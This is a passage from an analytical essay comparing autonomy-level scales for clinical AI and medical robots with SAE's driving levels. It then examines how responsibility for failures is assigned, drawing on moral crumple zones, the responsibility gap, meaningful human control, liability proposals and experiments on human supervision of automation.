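Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), at Imperial College London and the University of York, wrote a scale for CDS with a similar aim. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* illustrates each level with a car and with software that recommends or sets drug doses.

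| Level | Car | Drug dosing | Final decision and "burden of responsibility" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No assistance | Standard care | Human |
| 1 | GPS suggests a direction | Clinicians can see a recommendation | Human |
| 2 | Car follows its lane, driver keeps hands on the wheel | AI changes doses while doctors continually check | Human |
| 3 | Car asks the driver for help when it needs it | AI changes doses and alerts doctors when uncertain | AI |
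| 4 | Car has no driving controls | AI changes doses with no human backup | AI |

The parallel with driving is weak at the low end of the scale, since SAE excludes route planning from the DDT and a GPS guide would be Level 0 under J3016. The last column is a bigger problem because Festor and colleagues combine the final decision and the burden of responsibility under one heading, and enter "AI" for both from Level 3 up. Software can produce a decision, but according to Porter and colleagues it cannot owe anyone a duty, so the entry leaves open which person or company should answer for the decision.

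This scale is more useful as a guide to what a developer has to prove. At Level 1, a faulty system should do little harm because the clinical team can work without it, assuming bad advice doesn't sway clinicians. At Level 3, the system must be able to recognize when its output may be wrong, because nobody monitors it continuously.

Festor and colleagues add that the evidence depends on how the software learned. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs of skin tumours labelled with diagnoses, and developers can test it on more such examples. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions that maximizes a long-run reward. Their example is the AI Clinician, which recommends intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure.

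There is no agreed best treatment for sepsis to test the program against. For example, a large volume of fluid may help the heart now and damage the kidneys later. The developers can't let the program experiment on patients, and they have no simulator realistic enough to replace them. Records show only part of a patient's condition. An early dose may also affect an outcome weeks later, so the developers must choose whether to reward the program for immediate or delayed effects. The same level of autonomy can therefore require proof that is much harder to obtain for one product than for another.

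Radiologists have a scale that follows SAE even more closely. Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, who work for an imaging-software company, set out six levels in *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022). At Level 0 the radiologist does everything by hand. Level 1 covers digital storage and aids such as contrast adjustment. At Level 2 software helps with diagnosis and with deciding which scans to read first, but the radiologist must approve every final diagnosis. At Level 3 the software diagnoses without supervision under the conditions its developers trained it for, and a radiologist must be available to override it when those conditions are not met. At Level 4 a radiologist steps in only for complex cases that the software flags. At Level 5 the software handles a case from first diagnosis to written report.

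The levels keep SAE's names but are defined differently. A system that asks a person for help in hard cases resembles SAE's Level 3 but is Level 4 here. The top level is even stranger, because Ghuwalewala and colleagues expect human radiologists to keep making the final decision and think replacing them could be harmful.

### Sorting by what remains for the clinician

Also in 2021, David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia sorted FDA-approved machine-learning devices into three classes. The university's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* illustrates these classes with everyday products.

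With an assistive device, the work of the clinician and the machine overlaps. For example, both look for possible cancers on a breast scan, and the clinician decides whether to agree with the machine's marks. A device that provides "autonomous information" does a separate task, such as quantifying heart rhythm from an electrocardiogram (ECG), and the clinician uses the result. A device that makes an "autonomous decision" makes the clinical decision itself. For example, IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and a general practitioner can refer a patient based on its result without knowing how to read the photograph.

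Lyell's team also graded each device by the latest stage it automated in the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. A device that automates a later stage is not always more autonomous. Software that marks possible cancers automates the deciding stage, because each mark is a judgment about a spot, but it is assistive because a radiologist has to confirm the mark. Software that sharpens a blurry scan automates only the gathering stage, yet it can rank higher for autonomy because nobody repeats the sharpening.

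The team assigned the classes by reading the manufacturers' approved descriptions of each product. Many assistive devices came with a statement that the clinician keeps responsibility for the diagnosis or must not rely on the device alone. As with SAE's levels, the manufacturer's wording largely determines the class. Adding a sentence to the label could change a product's class from autonomous to assistive without any change to the software.

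*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) applied the same classes to a larger set of devices, about half of them assistive. According to Macquarie University, Lyell held that clinicians should always be responsible for decisions they make with such devices. That seems hard to apply to the general practitioner with the retinal photograph, who cannot check the result.

The AMA's classes serve a different purpose because they are part of Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes that the AMA maintains and that American doctors and insurers use for billing. The codes traditionally described a doctor's work. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains that the AMA needed terms for work that software now does. The AMA introduced these terms in Appendix S, which took effect in January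 2022.

Under the original definitions, which the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) still used, assistive software detects relevant data, augmentative software analyses or quantifies data, and autonomous software interprets data and reaches its own conclusions. Applicants for new codes had trouble telling the categories apart, especially assistive and augmentative, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. In May 2026 the CPT Editorial Panel approved new definitions, set out in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, that depend on what the software produces.

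| Class | What the software produces | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a score, category or conclusion | Interprets the data and reports |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or category that contributes to care | Uses it in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that takes effect unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it |
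| Autonomous, Level III | Treatment or other management that starts automatically | Reviews performance and may intervene |

The change from Level I to Level II, from needing approval to allowing an objection, is the same as the change between Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6. A product is called "autonomous" even at Level I, where it can do nothing to a patient until a clinician agrees, which would count as advice on most of the other scales. Richard Frank, who helped write the classes, said in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician".

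The revision also shows that software's category can depend heavily on the form of its answer. The 2025 text listed an ECG analysis that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction as assistive. Under the 2026 text, a risk score is augmentative, though assistive software may still use phrases such as "risk for". That distinction may make sense for billing, but it is little help in judging whether a doctor could have caught the software's mistake.

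### The dental scale and the robotics rubric

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 are meant to fix some of these problems. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) keeps the six levels but changes what a user has to state alongside them.

| Level | What the system does | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Serves as a passive tool | Clinician |
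| L1 | Highlights findings or speeds up routine work | Clinician |
| L2 | Recommends, then waits for approval | Clinician |
| L3 | Performs a predefined task after the dentist starts it | Clinician and system |
| L4 | Plans and carries out several steps, with human checks at set points | Institutions share it |
| L5 | Works from start to finish without real-time supervision | Institutions and regulators |

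Each level has a "clinical operating domain", a clinical version of SAE's ODD. It covers the setting, the type of patient and procedure, the imaging equipment, any reasons not to treat, and how long an action remains reversible. Shujaat compares software that plans the stages of an orthodontic aligner with a system that prepares bone for surgery. Both could be highly autonomous, but only the surgical system can remove bone that won't grow back soon enough to help the patient. At L3 the system must therefore stop for a check before any irreversible step.

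Shujaat also classifies functions, much as SAE classifies features. In one implant procedure, software that outlines the anatomy and waits for the dentist's confirmation is L2, while the robot that then guides the drill along the approved path is L3. If the implant ends up in the wrong place, an investigator would have to find out which function failed before the level could help.

The dental L5 covers only tightly restricted settings, such as a hypothetical mobile unit that treats simple problems in remote areas, which would be Level 4 on the SAE scale. The boundary between L1 and L2 is also unclear, since software that detects problems on dental X-rays is listed as an example of both. Shujaat acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme, including whether different people would assign the same levels.

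In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed robots across clinical care and concluded that a single autonomy label leaves out too much. They recommend reporting four things: the robot's ability to perceive, plan and act; the AI's ability to give advice, rank cases and explain itself; how much of the work the system does without constant human input; and which people set the goals, approve risky actions, can override the system and are responsible for the result.

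One of their examples is a robot that performs thyroid ultrasound scans by itself, while safety staff supervise the scan and clinicians interpret the findings. A report on all four dimensions would show that the robot has a great deal of freedom in moving the probe but much less in making the diagnosis, and that the person who could stop the probe may not be the person who could spot a wrong reading.

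Wu and colleagues sort systems into four levels. Under low autonomy, a person has continuous control, and under assistant autonomy, a person approves each recommendation or motion. Task-based systems carry out a bounded task under supervision. High-autonomy systems run several steps of a workflow under a general policy, while people review the exceptions. If a high-autonomy system harms a patient, no clinician may have approved the particular action, so an inquiry would have to look at who approved the policy.

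### One number, six meanings

Level 3 is where many of these schemes place an important change, but the change differs from scale to scale.

| Scale | What happens at Level 3 | Must a person keep watching? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, driving | System drives, user takes over on request | No |
| Yang and colleagues, surgical robots | Robot carries out a strategy that the surgeon selected or approved | Not closely |
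| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, medical AI | Software decides, with a clinician as backup | No |
| Festor and colleagues, CDS | AI changes the treatment and asks for help when uncertain | No |
| Ghuwalewala and colleagues, radiology | Software diagnoses under the conditions of its training | No |
| Shujaat, dentistry | System performs a task that the dentist has started | Yes |

A dentist supervising an L3 drilling robot is in much the same position as a driver using an SAE Level 2 feature. A lawyer who read the dental L3 as SAE Level 3 would wrongly conclude that the dentist did not have to watch the robot.

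### Three products on four scales

Examples of products make the disagreements clearer. A sepsis alert calculates a patient's risk from observations and test results and notifies the ward when the risk is high. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) treats such prediction as diagnostic decision support. Mammogram software marks suspicious areas for a radiologist who reads the whole image. A retinal screening system such as IDx-DR issues a result without a clinician interpreting the photograph.

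| Scale | Sepsis alert | Mammogram marks | Retinal screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Festor and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Lyell and colleagues | Autonomous decision | Assistive | Autonomous decision |
| AMA, 2026 definitions | Augmentative | Assistive | Autonomous, probably Level I |

Lyell's team classified mammogram software and retinal screening, and Frank and colleagues listed both kinds of product under the same broad AMA classes in 2022. The other entries are based on the published definitions, and some are debatable.

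The sepsis alert's placement varies the most. Lyell's team classed software that flags scans with signs of stroke as making an autonomous decision, because it determines which scan a radiologist should read first. A sepsis alert similarly helps determine which patient on a ward to examine first. But if the task is to diagnose sepsis, the alert only supplies information and drops a class. Festor and colleagues put stroke detection at Level 1, reasoning that it only supports clinicians. So one product can correctly be placed in the top class on one scale and just above "no AI" on another.

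Retinal screening is near the top of Bitterman's scale because no clinician stands by to read the photograph, but it falls short of Level 5 because it looks for one disease in a defined group of patients. Under the AMA's definitions, it probably belongs in the lowest autonomous level, since a doctor still has to make the referral. It fits poorly into Festor and colleagues' scale because they assume at Levels 3 and 4 that software that makes decisions also acts on the patient, while the retinal system leaves that to others. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char include the developer's acceptance of liability in their definition of autonomous AI, and the retinal system's developer has accepted liability for its results.

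For someone investigating a missed diagnosis, Lyell's question about overlap is probably the most useful of these criteria. The radiologist looked at the same mammogram as the software and had a chance to see the tumour, whereas perhaps nobody who could read the retinal photograph ever looked at it. The criterion is less helpful for the sepsis alert. If the software misses a patient, it gives no alert, and the nurses and doctors still seeing that patient may or may not notice the signs themselves. A class based on the software's output is a much better description of what happens when the alert sounds than of what happens when it doesn't.

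### How clinical work differs from driving

SAE could divide driving into parts because drivers everywhere do roughly the same things. Medicine has no agreed equivalent of the DDT. The IEC's four functions (generating, selecting, executing and monitoring) come closest, but they could describe almost any activity, so they don't define what the task is. Yang and colleagues regarded this as the key issue for medical robots, because the range of tasks, environments, technologies and risks is "practically limitless".

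A system's level can depend on how its task is defined. The retinal system does the whole task if that task is detecting retinopathy in a photograph, but if the task is looking after the eyesight of someone with diabetes, it does a small part and people do the rest. Both descriptions are accurate, and a manufacturer and a hospital might each prefer the description that assigns more of the task to the other.

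Supervision also happens on different timescales in vehicles and medicine. A driver supervising a Level 2 feature has to respond within seconds, while a clinician may check a result hours after the software produced it. Under the AMA's Level III, a doctor may review the software's performance over several interventions before judging whether the treatment is meeting its goals. In sepsis care, as Festor and colleagues point out, a drug can change blood pressure at once and affect the kidneys hours or days later. "Human oversight" could therefore mean someone who can prevent the harm or someone who only learns of it afterwards. Most of the scales don't clearly distinguish the two, which matters a great deal to anyone accused of failing to intervene.

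A vehicle usually has one driver at a time, even if that person is remote, but clinical work often involves several people. Wu and colleagues describe nurses and technicians who position patients, prepare instruments and watch for discomfort that a robot might miss. In some remote ultrasound systems, a specialist elsewhere leads the scan while an assistant beside the patient handles positioning and safety. A table that assigns monitoring to "the human" doesn't show which of the two should have noticed that the patient was in pain. Patients take part too, because they can move during a procedure, or refuse or fail to tolerate one that is technically possible.

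Fallback is harder to define in medicine than in driving. A car that can no longer drive can usually stop, and SAE can define a minimal risk condition because a stopped car is usually safer than one out of control. A surgeon can't make a half-finished operation safe by walking away, and stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure may be the most dangerous option. Wu and colleagues note that a pause may be acceptable in a low-risk workflow but may require an immediate handover in surgery. Some clinical software does have a safe fallback. For example, a screening program that can't interpret a photograph can withhold its result and send the patient to a specialist. Whether a safe state exists depends on the procedure, so it can't be inferred from the autonomy level.

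It is also harder to detect when medical software is being used outside its limits. A car can use mapping data to detect that it has left the motorway, but medical software may have no comparable signal that a patient differs from those in its training data. Ghuwalewala and colleagues cite a COVID-19 detection model, developed with data from hospitals in Hong Kong, that performed well on Chinese data but worse on German data. Shujaat warns that poorly calibrated software can be overconfident in such unfamiliar cases. Software may therefore continue to give confident answers outside its clinical operating domain, even when that domain is correctly defined.

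The people who borrowed the driving model knew about many of these differences. Bitterman and colleagues argued that the usual division into assistive and autonomous software was too crude, and that graded levels would help regulators assess risk and set standards for evaluation. Festor and colleagues used cars because readers can easily picture them, but insisted that a level means something only for a particular task and environment. They compared a lawnmower that cuts badly with a car that leaves its lane on a motorway. Shujaat valued SAE's scheme because it makes roles, supervision and operating limits explicit.

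Lee and colleagues argue that ideas inherited from cars and factory robots do not adequately describe surgical robotics, yet they also use a scale of six levels. They wanted a common baseline for regulators, surgeons and manufacturers, without which it would be difficult to describe a robot's growing role. That is a good reason to borrow SAE's questions about who monitors, who takes over and under what conditions, but a weaker reason to borrow the numbers, which can lead people to assume that a surgeon at Level 3 has the same job as a driver at Level 3.

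## Arguments for and against reading responsibility off a level

Engineers and clinicians wrote the scales to describe machines, but because the scales list who does what, people can also use them to assign blame quickly. If the scale gave a function to one party and that function failed, the argument goes, that party is responsible. By this reasoning, the driver is responsible for the San Antonio crash, because at Level 2 it was the driver's job to notice a stopped car, and nobody responded to the stopped Honda.

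SAE says that the roles it defines are not legal ones, but people infer legal responsibility from its levels anyway. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017), a US think tank, wrote of the SAE levels "and the corresponding assignment of liability", as though liability followed from the level. It doubted that the assignment was fair at Levels 2 and 3, where a car can hand its driver "the hot potato".

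This reasoning is older than the levels. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the traditional rule for machines, under which an operator who uses a machine as the manufacturer specified accepts responsibility for what follows. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. The operating manual transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do, and a level is in effect a very short operating manual. Matthias thinks that even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

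### The case for the inference

People can only act on duties they know about in advance. A driver who knows that Level 2 requires her to watch the road can put her phone away, but she can't act on a duty that a court first identifies three years later. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who proposed the four operating modes, warn that if legislators leave questions about such duties to judges, the answers will come slowly and may differ from state to state.

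If responsibility follows the level, insurers can also estimate in advance which crashes a driver's policy will have to cover and which will be the manufacturer's responsibility. Without such a rule, they have to guess how courts will treat each new feature.

Another argument, based on incentives, is that whoever can fix a fault should pay for the harm it causes. A passenger cannot repair the software of a Level 4 car, so making the passenger pay for its mistakes would not make the next car safer. Koopman (2023) gives this reason in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* for holding manufacturers responsible when their systems drive negligently. Manufacturers might not end up worse off. Bryant Walker Smith, a technology-policy scholar at the University of South Carolina, says in Stanford CIS's *Who's Responsible When a Self-Driving Car Crashes?* that they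 may bear a larger share of a much smaller total liability.

Inferring responsibility from the level works best at the top of the scale. If an owner sends a car off to park itself and it hits someone, the injured person can tell immediately from the level that the owner was not driving, so nobody has to reconstruct where the owner was looking.

### Five conditions

People who infer responsibility from a level of automation rarely state the conditions their inference depends on. The five conditions below are a reconstruction and do not come from any one author.

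| Condition | What has to be true | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The label fits the system as people actually used it | A Level 4 prototype whose "passenger" is a test driver |
| Ability | The person could do the task left to them | A driver who has to take over instantaneously |
| Knowledge | The person knew the task was theirs | A driver who thinks a hands-free car watches the road |
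| Completeness | The scale names all the parties who matter | A remote assistant who mistakes a solid object for an empty bag |
| Records | Evidence shows who was doing what | A car that keeps no log of its requests to take over |

The ability condition is close to Porter and colleagues' requirement that a duty be achievable, and researchers can test it by experiment. The knowledge condition is harder to meet than it looks. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) quotes NHTSA guidance that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver.

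Levels are incomplete as a guide to responsibility more often than the example suggests. SAE's table has two parties, a person and a system, but a system cannot owe a duty or pay a hospital bill. Even in the easy case of the self-parking car, knowing that the system was driving does not establish which company is responsible. It could be the car maker, the software supplier or the firm that last serviced the sensors.

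How much each condition matters depends on the kind of responsibility. Ability and knowledge matter a great deal for moral blame but hardly at all for strict product liability. Missing records make it harder to establish who is to blame, but they don't make anyone less blameworthy.

Even when all five conditions hold, it follows only that someone neglected a task. An investigator must also ask whether doing the task would have prevented the crash. If a lorry drops its load two metres in front of a Level 2 car, even a fully attentive driver may hit it.

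### Automation changes the job that is left

Dekker and Woods objected that the Fitts list treats functions as separable. Reading responsibility off a level makes the same assumption, so their objection applies to it too. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and colleagues, 2013) calls this assumption the "substitution myth" and gives the example of a household robot. The robot may do many things "on its own", but its owner now has to set its goals, monitor it and correct it, which takes different skills from doing the housework.

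Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in support of a 2012 US Defense Science Board task force, which had told the Department of Defense to stop arguing about definitions of levels of autonomy. The task force found that a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and that people and computers may divide each one differently. Bradshaw and colleagues add that "autonomy" has two meanings, and that a single level does not distinguish between self-sufficiency (how well a machine can manage by itself) and self-directedness (how much freedom people allow it). Giving a lot of freedom to a machine with little competence is over-trust.

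The problem with reading responsibility off a level is that success at one function can cause failure at another. When a car steers smoothly for forty minutes, its driver has very little to do, and the driver's attention wanders. The table makes watching the road the driver's job, so the lapse counts as the driver's failure, even though the driver might well have been watching if the steering had been worse. SAE's list of the parts of driving also leaves out anticipating what the car is about to miss, which is a large part of a Level 2 driver's job.

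Some of this criticism does not apply to SAE, which classifies features and accepts that one car can have several. The law can also deal with people whose actions affect one another. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019), an article by a US law firm, predicts that "comparative fault", where a court divides the blame between the parties, will remain an issue in crashes of partly automated cars. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves write that only people are held responsible for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority to give a machine. Their advice is mainly for designers, but investigators can take from it that a level of automation cannot explain why the driver stopped watching, and that the cause may lie with the manufacturer.

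### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when nobody looks for that explanation, the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

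One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission that knew about the plant's deeper problems still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

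Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. They had about four minutes to recover from it. Two of the pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus aircraft. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that plane.

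Elish points out that, for certification purposes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, which left only the pilots to blame. The levels in J3016 allow the same reasoning by elimination. A lapse that comes from an inherent limit of a Level 2 feature is not a "system failure", so the only failure left in the table may be the driver's.

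Elish writes that the Three Mile Island operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, so she is not claiming that operators are innocent. She also writes that holding people accountable makes sense because machines cannot be accountable in the same way, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. A defender of the US rule that the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft could argue that it gives one person a strong reason to prepare for a brief, severe emergency.

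Her evidence is also limited. She chose a few famous accidents and examined the news coverage, which shows that moral crumple zones can form but not how often. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. People blamed its software and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and the press reported the story only after investigators had spent months on it. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely right after a highly publicized accident. She studies public blame and leaves legal liability to others.

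In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) fear that clinicians will draw liability away from software as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In their example, a program reads a diabetic patient's electronic records and recommends starting insulin. The doctor can accept or replace the recommendation, but may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

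The doctor is also the easiest person to sue. A product liability claim against the software company requires proving a defect in a program that hardly anyone can interpret. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital, as employer, has the money to pay. Lawton and colleagues say that describing a product as support for clinicians makes it cheaper and quicker to bring to market, which gives developers a reason to describe it that way. A label that a company chose to get through regulation can therefore determine who looks guilty, which violates the match condition.

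One reply is that a doctor who sensibly relied on good software and got a bad result may not have been negligent. Another is that the hospital usually pays in practice. Lawton and colleagues respond to the second point that the hospital pays because the doctor was found to be at fault, and that doctors can suffer depression and worse after such incidents. The lead author, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared an interest as "a potential liability sink".

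They think doctors could accept liability much more comfortably if the program predicted the likely effects of each treatment and left the choice to the doctor and patient, because doctors would then understand the decision and really be making it. They object to a badly designed job rather than to clinicians' liability as such, so their complaint belongs under the ability condition.

### When nobody had enough control

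At the higher levels, where the table's entry is "system", there may be no person to blame. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He argued that people deserve to be held responsible only for what they can control, and that neither the operator nor the manufacturer can control a machine that learns. The manufacturer of an ordinary program can inspect each instruction, but the developer of a neural network, which stores what it has learned as numerical weights, can only test it and see what it does. If the machine goes on learning after delivery, its behaviour also depends on the places and people it has encountered.

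One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in remote areas with no senior pathologist. Its developers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. When it wrongly identifies cancer in a healthy person, the local staff cannot check the result and the developers have done what they could. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose of a program meant for places without one.

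This example seems to me to undermine the argument it illustrates. The developers could not predict which healthy patient would get a frightening result, but they chose to have more such results. People can be responsible for a risk they knowingly created without foreseeing each instance of it. Matthias nearly concedes this in a note, where he says a company might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. He sets this aside as a different question, though it may be the main question for an injured person.

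*When Doctors and AI Interact* makes a similar argument. Software is not aware of its decisions as its own, so it cannot be responsible for them. The people who build and use it have to create conditions in which its risks are manageable, and they are responsible for the harm if they don't. The paper also opposes fully automated systems in medicine, which would rule out Matthias's remote clinic.

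Victims can also be compensated when nobody is to blame. Matthias himself points out that societies often spread the cost of such accidents through taxes or insurance. His argument is strongest against a table that lists "AI" as bearing the burden of responsibility, as Festor and colleagues' table does from Level 3 up.

### Meaningful human control

A different approach starts with the control people had over the outcome and ignores the label. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply that account and suggested it could apply to cars as well.

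They first explain why a human presence is not enough. A person can be "in the loop" and only push a button when a light comes on. A person can also make a real difference to events without having meaningful control, for example because they don't understand what the machine can do or cannot react properly in the circumstances. The account builds on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that responsibility depends on a capacity to respond to reasons.

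The theory has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, specify that this person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it.

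"System" here includes the car, the driver, the road signs, the traffic rules and the institutions behind them. A driverless car could therefore be under more human control than a car with a driver, if it responds reliably to the intentions of its designers and of the people who make the traffic rules. On SAE's scale, more automation means that the person in the car does less, but on this theory people in general don't necessarily control less.

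Mecacci and Santoni de Sio contrast this with the three kinds of driving effort that SAE borrowed from John Michon. If control only means that a car follows someone's plans, a person who picks a destination and falls asleep is in control of the car. They think this notion of control is far too undemanding to support judgements about responsibility.

Critics have asked which reasons a system should track. A car that speeds because its driver is late is responding to a human reason. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, meaning what people ought to take into account, and that tracking the wrong reasons is morally problematic. It also argues that if tracking is to help determine who is responsible, the theory conflicts with moral views on which everyone has the same reasons, including many versions of consequentialism. This conflict probably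 matters little to an accident investigator, since everyone agrees that a car should not drive into a lorry.

### One Level 2 crash, two answers

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Skadden, the car was travelling at 74 miles per hour, and the driver, who was not paying attention, had seven seconds to avoid the collision. At that speed a car covers about 230 metres in seven seconds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the system mistook the white truck for a piece of sky.

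Under the simple inference, the driver is responsible because Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, which made watching for trucks his job, and he did not do it although he had seven seconds.

By the standard of meaningful human control, tracking clearly failed, because neither the car nor the driver, who counts as part of the system, responded to the truck. Tracing depends on what people knew. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that it typically breaks down in cars of this kind because nobody has both the understanding and the responsibility. The manufacturer knows the limits of the technology, and perhaps of its drivers, but uses terms and conditions to shift all the responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts it but badly overestimates the car, or overestimates their own ability to take over.

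| Question | Simple inference | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | The driver did not watch the road | Car and driver together failed to respond to the truck |
| Which period matters? | The last seven seconds | Also the years of design, marketing and instruction |
| What must an investigator learn about the driver? | Whether he was watching | Also what he understood about the car and himself |
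| Who may be at fault? | The driver | The driver, the manufacturer or both |
| Who should pay? | The driver, if liability follows the role | The theory does not say |

The two methods sometimes give the same answer. If the driver knew that Autopilot could miss a truck crossing the road and looked away anyway, he had both the understanding and the responsibility. Tracing leads to him, and he is to blame under both methods. The answers differ if he sincerely believed that the car would stop. He is still to blame under the simple inference, which doesn't take his beliefs into account. Under meaningful human control, attention turns to whoever let him believe it.

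Inferring responsibility directly from the level is much easier than applying meaningful human control, and it always identifies a responsible party. Meaningful human control requires evidence about people's beliefs, which is hard to get when the driver is dead, and applying it can show that nobody was properly in control. It was proposed mainly as a set of design requirements. Blaming the manufacturer when tracing fails requires the further premise that a company should not sell a car whose safety depends on an understanding its buyers don't have. That premise seems right to me, but it is a separate moral claim that many manufacturers would dispute.

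### Widen and Koopman's rules for shared driving

Widen and Koopman want to keep the certainty of the simple inference without making the driver a moral crumple zone. Their proposal starts with a legal fiction, the "computer driver". Under the rule they propose in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a court could find the computer driver negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence.

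This would spare the victim an argument about software. A pedestrian hit by a car that ran a red light would only have to show that it ran the light, as in a claim against a human driver. Koopman would use ordinary negligence for everyday collisions and keep product liability for its more usual role. The fiction also has a constitutional purpose in the United States. Widen and Koopman (2023) explain in *Winning the Imitation Game* that treating the software as a driver, not as equipment, keeps decisions about liability with the states instead of letting them move to the federal government.

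The law would then need to specify who has the duty of care at each moment, and the proposal assigns it by Koopman's four modes instead of by SAE level. For supervised automation, the "awkward middle", Koopman stresses that the car must have effective driver monitoring and that the person must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know that they should. Clear limits on when a driver counts as negligent would also stop a manufacturer from using the driver's mistakes as a defense against every claim.

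For the 2016 crash, the proposal would probably give an answer between the other two. An attentive human would have braked for a truck across the road, so the computer driver was negligent. The human driver's share of the responsibility would depend on how well the car checked that he was watching and whether he should have known to step in.

That last question is still hard, because a driver looking at a phone does not know that anything is wrong, and a jury would have to decide whether his not knowing counts for or against him. The proposal at least makes the manufacturer's monitoring part of the case, which the simple inference does not.

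Criminal law raises a problem that compensation cannot solve. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) considers a Level 3 car that runs a red light and causes a fatal crash, or speeds badly enough to commit a felony, without asking its user to take over. Widen and Koopman think such cases show that the industry is wrong to call existing law sufficient for questions of civil liability, because the user was allowed to look away and a prosecutor cannot put a computer driver in prison.

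## Experiments on how well people perform the tasks left to them

Researchers test the ability condition by giving volunteers the task a level of automation leaves to a person, making the machine fail and recording how the volunteers cope. In these experiments, people supervise cars, take over from them and check medical software less reliably than the scales assume, though the system's design makes a considerable difference. Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes failures harder to handle.

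### The lumberjack effect

Human-factors researchers say "the taller the tree, the harder it falls" to express the idea that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, illustrates this with software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but make them perform worse when it makes a mistake.

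The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two others published in 2014. In each experiment, people did a task with at least two degrees of automation. Most of the participants were students. The experiments measured success in different ways, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and calculated how consistently performance rose or fell as automation increased. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if performance improves at every step and −1 if it worsens at every step.

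| Experiments | While the automation worked | After it failed |
|---|---|---|
| All those with the relevant data | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| Those that went from analysing information to choosing an action | +0.68 | −0.90 |

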